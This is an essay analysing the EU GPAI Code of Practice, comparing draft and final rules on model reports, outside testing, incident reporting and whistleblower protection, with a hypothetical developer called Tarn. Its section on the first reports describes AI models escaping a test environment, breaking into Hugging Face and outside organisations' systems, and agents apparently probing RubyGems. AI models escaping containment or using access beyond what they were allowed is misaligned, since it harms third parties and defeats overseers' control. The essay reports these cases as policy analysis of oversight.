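ACT wanted the Code to accept model cards and system cards instead. Many developers already publish these with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and limits. The drafters had themselves asked how much work Measure 22 would add to this practice. It may add very little for a company with a thorough card. But the draft lists what an SSR must contain, whereas developers can decide what to put in a card, so Tarn could leave the hacking exercises out of its card.

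CDT Europe was more concerned about businesses that build products on these models. A firm that uses Tarn's model to sort job applications, for example, needs to know how Tarn tested the model and what those tests missed. Under the draft's documentation rules, much of this information would go only to the AI Office. CDT Europe thought the drafters might have expected such firms to find it in the published SSRs, but it found the link between the two sets of rules unclear. It asked that the documentation these firms receive directly include the information. That would be more reliable, since Tarn could redact passages its customers need before publishing its SSRs.

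### What the final Code kept and changed

Samwald and colleagues kept most of these disclosure measures but changed when information is shared and how much. The final Code calls the SSF the "Framework" and the SSR the "Model Report".

| Subject | First draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a new model | Before training | No rule of its own; Article 52(1) applies |
| Framework | AI Office has access to the latest version | Unredacted access within five business days of internal approval, with a log of changes |
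| Report on a model | Before the decision it concerns | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Same report for company and regulator | Required | Dropped |
| Warning of substantial risk | Required | No separate duty; the company updates its report |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing | Required, with two exceptions |
| Records | No set period | Technical descriptions kept for at least ten years after release |
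| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary |

The log of changes deals with the problem of the replaced file because Tarn would have to record that it had raised its limit and explain why. The new timing of reports is a step backwards. Under the first draft, officials would have received an SSR before Tarn made decisions during development and before it decided to launch. Now the report may arrive on launch day, or even three weeks later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. A company that uses a powerful model only internally doesn't have to send a Model Report until it puts the model on the market.

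ACT got part of what it wanted on Sub-Measures 13.8 and 20.4. The final Code no longer requires the AI Office and the company to use the same report. However, companies must record their "key decisions" on systemic risk and show the record to the AI Office on request, which could reveal more about internal decision-making than the SSR would have. If somebody defeats Tarn's filters, Tarn must update its Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The AI Office will probably get a fuller account than it would have under Sub-Measure 20.4, but later.

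*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, reports that civil society groups objected to the third draft partly because it retreated from third-party evaluation by default. The final Code makes outside evaluation before release the default, in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for models that are at least as safe as an existing model that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. The second is for companies that have searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the exception in its Model Report.

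The second exception is a sensible answer to the shortage of evaluators, although a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. CAIDP did not get the accreditation requirement it wanted for evaluators. Instead, they need relevant expertise and good information security, and must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. It is unclear how the rule on dependence applies to a testing firm that earns a third of its income from Tarn.

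The access rules are much stronger than in the first draft. Evaluators should get enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, they should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A test of Tarn's filtered model might show only how well it refuses requests, not what an attacker could do after getting past the filters.

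After releasing a model, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, unless it qualifies for the exception for similarly safe models. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. They also may not normally delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

The publication requirements shrank the most. Companies now publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information without having to weigh this against the benefit to society. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that BSA seemed more open to the final Code, particularly because it protects trade secrets. A summary can be worse for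 readers than a heavily redacted report, because redactions show that something is missing.

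## Reporting incidents and protecting staff who report wrongdoing

Measure 18 of the European Commission's first draft deals with harm that has happened or nearly happened, whereas safety reports and outside tests mostly concern harm a model might cause. Measure 19 deals with employees who believe their company is breaking the rules.

### The duty to report

Measure 18 largely repeats the duty in Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", but limits it to incidents that originate from a Signatory's own models. The drafters had few examples to follow. Even in July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

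Under Sub-Measure 18.1, companies set up processes for incident reporting, including designating staff, and report near misses as well as serious incidents. Designating staff matters because an engineer who fixes a fault may otherwise see it as a routine bug and delete the logs. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission later made a similar point, that providers should keep records continuously because signs of a coming incident are easily lost or overwritten before anyone notices the incident.

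Under Sub-Measure 18.2, companies decide in advance which corrective measures they may take and when. Tarn, the provider from the earlier examples, might decide to take its model offline whenever its filters fail for more than ten minutes. Deciding this in advance saves time, and nobody has to argue for switching off a profitable product during a crisis.

The draft asks which measures would be suitable and what companies could do if they publish their models for anyone to download. Tarn can switch off a model on its own servers but can't retrieve copies from other people's computers. The same problem limits a power the AI Office gained in August 2026, which Wilson Sonsini describes as asking a provider to withdraw or recall a model in serious cases.

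The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee wanted corrective measures to be proportionate to an incident's consequences for human, natural, social, manufactured or financial "capital". A company would then not have to respond to a billing error as it would to a poisoning. But the measures should also reflect how bad the harm could have been, because a company often has to act before it knows the consequences, and a near miss has none.

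### What counts as a serious incident

The first draft does not define a serious incident. The drafters asked whether to borrow the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes in its guide to the reporting rules. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
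- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also raises the question of how companies could apply the same threshold for "serious" to every case.

The definition raises another difficulty for general-purpose models because it concerns AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. The system also includes an interface and other software, and often comes from a different company than the model. Suppose a firm called Holm builds an assistant for hospital pharmacists on Tarn's model. The model suggests ten times the right dose, Holm's software fails to catch the error, and a patient dies. Holm's system has clearly had a serious incident. Tarn's model contributed to it, but Tarn may never hear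 about the patient, and Holm may not know why the model made the mistake.

The first draft of the Code raises the question of when a model has "indirectly led" to an incident. Under a strict test, a patient's death after a wrong answer from the model would count only if the patient would have lived had the answer been correct. A looser test would require only that the model contributed. The strict test could leave out many cyberattacks, because a skilled attacker can often say that they would have managed without the model.

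### A filter that fails for six hours

At two in the morning, a faulty update switches off the filters that stop Tarn's model from helping with cyberattacks. Engineers restore them at eight. The logs show that the model answered 30 requests that the filters would have blocked, but nobody knows of any attack.

This is not a serious incident under Article 3(49), because it has not led to any of the listed harms. Most people would probably call it a near miss, but the first draft does not define that term either. If nobody had asked for help with an attack during those six hours, even that label would be doubtful. Tarn could also argue that the failure did not "originate from" its model, since the filters are separate software.

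If the failure is a near miss, Tarn's designated staff must report it to the AI Office. Holm has no duty under Measure 18, even if it noticed the failure first, because only Signatories make these commitments. The draft sets no deadline for reporting near misses. It requires Signatories to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. Tarn could therefore report the failure that afternoon or include it in a quarterly summary. It would have to act sooner only if it had strong reason to expect an attack, because Sub-Measure 20.4 separately requires a warning in that case.

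Suppose that three weeks later someone uses one of the 30 answers to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The harm is now serious enough, but Tarn still needs a test for indirect causation to know whether its model led to it. Tarn also needs to know whether the delay started when the filters failed, when the patient died, or when it found the connection.

### Should companies report near misses?

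ACT wanted the drafters to delete near misses from the Code. It called them "non-incidents" and argued that reporting them would serve no public interest. Its position had some legal support, because Article 55(1)(c) mentions only serious incidents.

Aviation history suggests that ACT was wrong about the public interest. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and air traffic controllers report close calls to NASA in confidence. EU law now requires aviation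 staff to report many dangerous events even if no accident follows.

AI companies are in a similar position to those airlines, since a trick that defeats one company's filters may well work on another's. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns high-risk AI systems, also lists early warning among the purposes of incident reporting, and warnings come late if the regulator is told only about deaths and disasters.

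The comparison has limits. A plane almost hitting a mountain is rare and obvious, whereas a popular chatbot may give thousands of borderline answers a day. Without a definition, the AI Office could receive far too many reports or almost none. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, because the AI Office can now impose fines, while NASA can't punish anyone. The Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. ACT would have had a stronger case if it had asked for a narrow definition instead of deletion.

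### Incidents in the final Code

The final Code keeps the Act's definition of a serious incident but applies it to incidents involving models. A company must report if its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms below, or if the company suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the model's involvement.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
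|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The short deadlines for infrastructure and cybersecurity make sense because a quick warning may stop the damage from spreading. Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, so this row may go further than the Act. The Code still has no detailed test for indirect causation, but the rule on suspicion reduces the need for one. In the hospital case, Tarn would have to report the attack within five days of suspecting that its model was involved, even without proof.

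The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, victims, chain of events and company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. Companies keep their records for at least five years. They must also look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the media and social media, and tell firms like Holm how to report problems to them. These two duties should make it harder for Tarn to miss the pharmacy case.

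ACT got most of what it wanted on near misses. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", which would include Tarn's six-hour failure. Companies do not have to report near misses separately, but a report on a serious incident should include data on any near misses that are likely connected to it. A company must also update its Model Report if a near miss seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Tarn could conclude that its failure did not undermine those reasons, because its engineers had fixed the fault, and the AI Office would then not learn of the failure.

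The Code also lists near misses involving similar models as a possible reason for an update. But companies have the same problem airlines had in 1974: they can't respond to a rival's near miss unless somebody tells them about it, and no rule requires anyone to do so.

### The first reports

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the public and the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) describe these events in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be.

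Others doubt that even this incident was reportable. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but as MLex (2026) reported, it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. It would be odd if a company had to tell the regulator less because its model had escaped before launch. The final Code's commitment to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" seems to avoid that result for Signatories, but the Code is voluntary and doesn't determine what the Act requires of providers that haven't signed.

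Two other cases involving OpenAI were less clear. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had apparently tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In the other case, agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this either, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying it had. Both could be right if OpenAI filed the report after Euractiv's article appeared.

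The German case resembles Tarn's six-hour failure. TNW pointed out that the agents had stolen nothing and nobody had shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious" fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach seemed to be the worst of its known incidents. The wording allows that reading, and a company that follows it will not report many of the events others could learn from.

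By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

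### Protection for whistleblowers

The RubyGems case became public only when outside researchers disclosed it, months after it happened. Employees can often report incidents sooner. A Tarn engineer might know, for example, that a manager had recorded the six-hour failure as a minor bug to avoid reporting it.

In Measure 19, Signatories commit to set up whistleblowing channels and give "appropriate whistleblowing protections to covered persons and activities". The draft does not explain which protections are appropriate or who is covered. The Measure's only Sub-Measure, 19.1, requires Signatories to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, "provided such a mailbox is operational". No such mailbox existed in November 2024, so Signatories would at first have had nothing to do under this Sub-Measure.

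The draft could cover whistleblower protection briefly because Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's Whistleblowing Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, directors, trainees, former staff and job applicants. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach that the Directive covers, but they do not need proof.

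Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel for reports. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it. Whistleblowers can also go straight to a public authority, which generally has the same deadlines but may take six months to respond in justified cases. The Directive protects people who go to the press only in certain situations, for instance if an earlier report to an authority led to no appropriate action or the public is in imminent danger.

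Employers may not retaliate by dismissal, demotion, a bad reference or any other means. If Tarn dismissed the engineer two weeks after the report, the engineer would only have to show a court that they had made the report and then lost their job. The court would presume retaliation, and Tarn would have to prove that it had other, justified grounds. This helps employees, who can rarely prove why a manager made a decision.

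The Directive's main weakness for AI safety is that it protects reports about breaches of law, not danger in general. An engineer who thinks a legal release is reckless may have no protection. Breaking a commitment in a voluntary code is not automatically a breach of law either. However, the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is broad, so many serious complaints could plausibly allege a breach of it.

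### Six proposed additions

Brundage and Ball found Measure 19 "quite vague" and proposed six additions. Several of these additions would have given European staff less protection than the Directive does.

| Brundage and Ball's proposal | Whistleblowing Directive |
|---|---|
| Cover all full-time employees of frontier AI developers | Also covers part-time staff, contractors, former staff and others |
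| Protect them from retaliation by employers | Same, and the employer must justify its actions |
| Cover reports to a government authority, but not public disclosure of company secrets | Also covers internal reports and, in some situations, public disclosure |
| Require a good-faith concern based on direct evidence of a breach of the AI Act | Requires only reasonable grounds; motive does not matter |
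| Have the AI Office receive, evaluate and redirect reports | Requires member states to provide such channels, but not the AI Office |
| Have security experts help the AI Office protect reports from theft and leaks | Requires confidentiality from companies and national authorities |

The limit to full-time employees is the clearest step backwards. Companies often use contractors to test models, and they may be the first to see that a safeguard does not work. The requirement for direct evidence would also exclude an engineer who had heard about the unreported failure from a trusted colleague but had not seen the logs.

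The last two proposals were more useful, because the Directive did not oblige the AI Office to set up its own channel. The first also had an advantage not shown in the table, which is that a company can promise in a code to protect all its employees, including those in California. The Directive generally doesn't protect people employed under American law. Measure 19 would have added substantially to the law if the drafters had combined that reach with the Directive's wider list of protected people.

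### The final Code and the AI Office's tool

The final Code covers whistleblowing in Measure 8.3, under which companies promote a "healthy risk culture", and not in a separate measure. Among the possible signs of such a culture, the Code lists telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. This protection is broader than the Directive's in one respect, because it covers risks as well as breaches of law. But these are only examples, so a company could point to other signs instead. The final Code also drops the commitment to tell staff about the AI Office's mailbox.

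The mailbox opened on 24 November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to a provider can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure inbox through which the AI Office can ask an anonymous whistleblower further questions. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It then gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

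Whistleblower organisations welcomed the tool. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* called it the first specialised channel of its kind in the world, and noted that it also accepts reports on how AI companies govern themselves. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) praised the confidentiality rules, under which only three staff members receive the reports and the AI Office needs a whistleblower's consent to share their identity. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, had advised on the tool's policies, so it was not neutral. It acknowledged that it could not verify the protections in practice.

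For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no automatic legal protection. The Directive was not due to cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, although some people already had protection under other EU laws, such as those on privacy or product safety. AIWI argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. The argument is reasonable, but the Directive lists the specific product safety laws it covers. No court had settled the question, so an employee who relied on AIWI's reading would have risked their job.

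According to Pingen, the Directive covers reports about breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026, so a whistleblower at a company in Paris or Berlin should now have much stronger protection. Many people who build the most capable models work in the United States. They can also use the tool, but AIWI warns that the EU's ban on retaliation will not protect them. American securities law may protect some of them if their information shows that a company misled its shareholders, though AIWI advises them to consult a lawyer before reporting anything.
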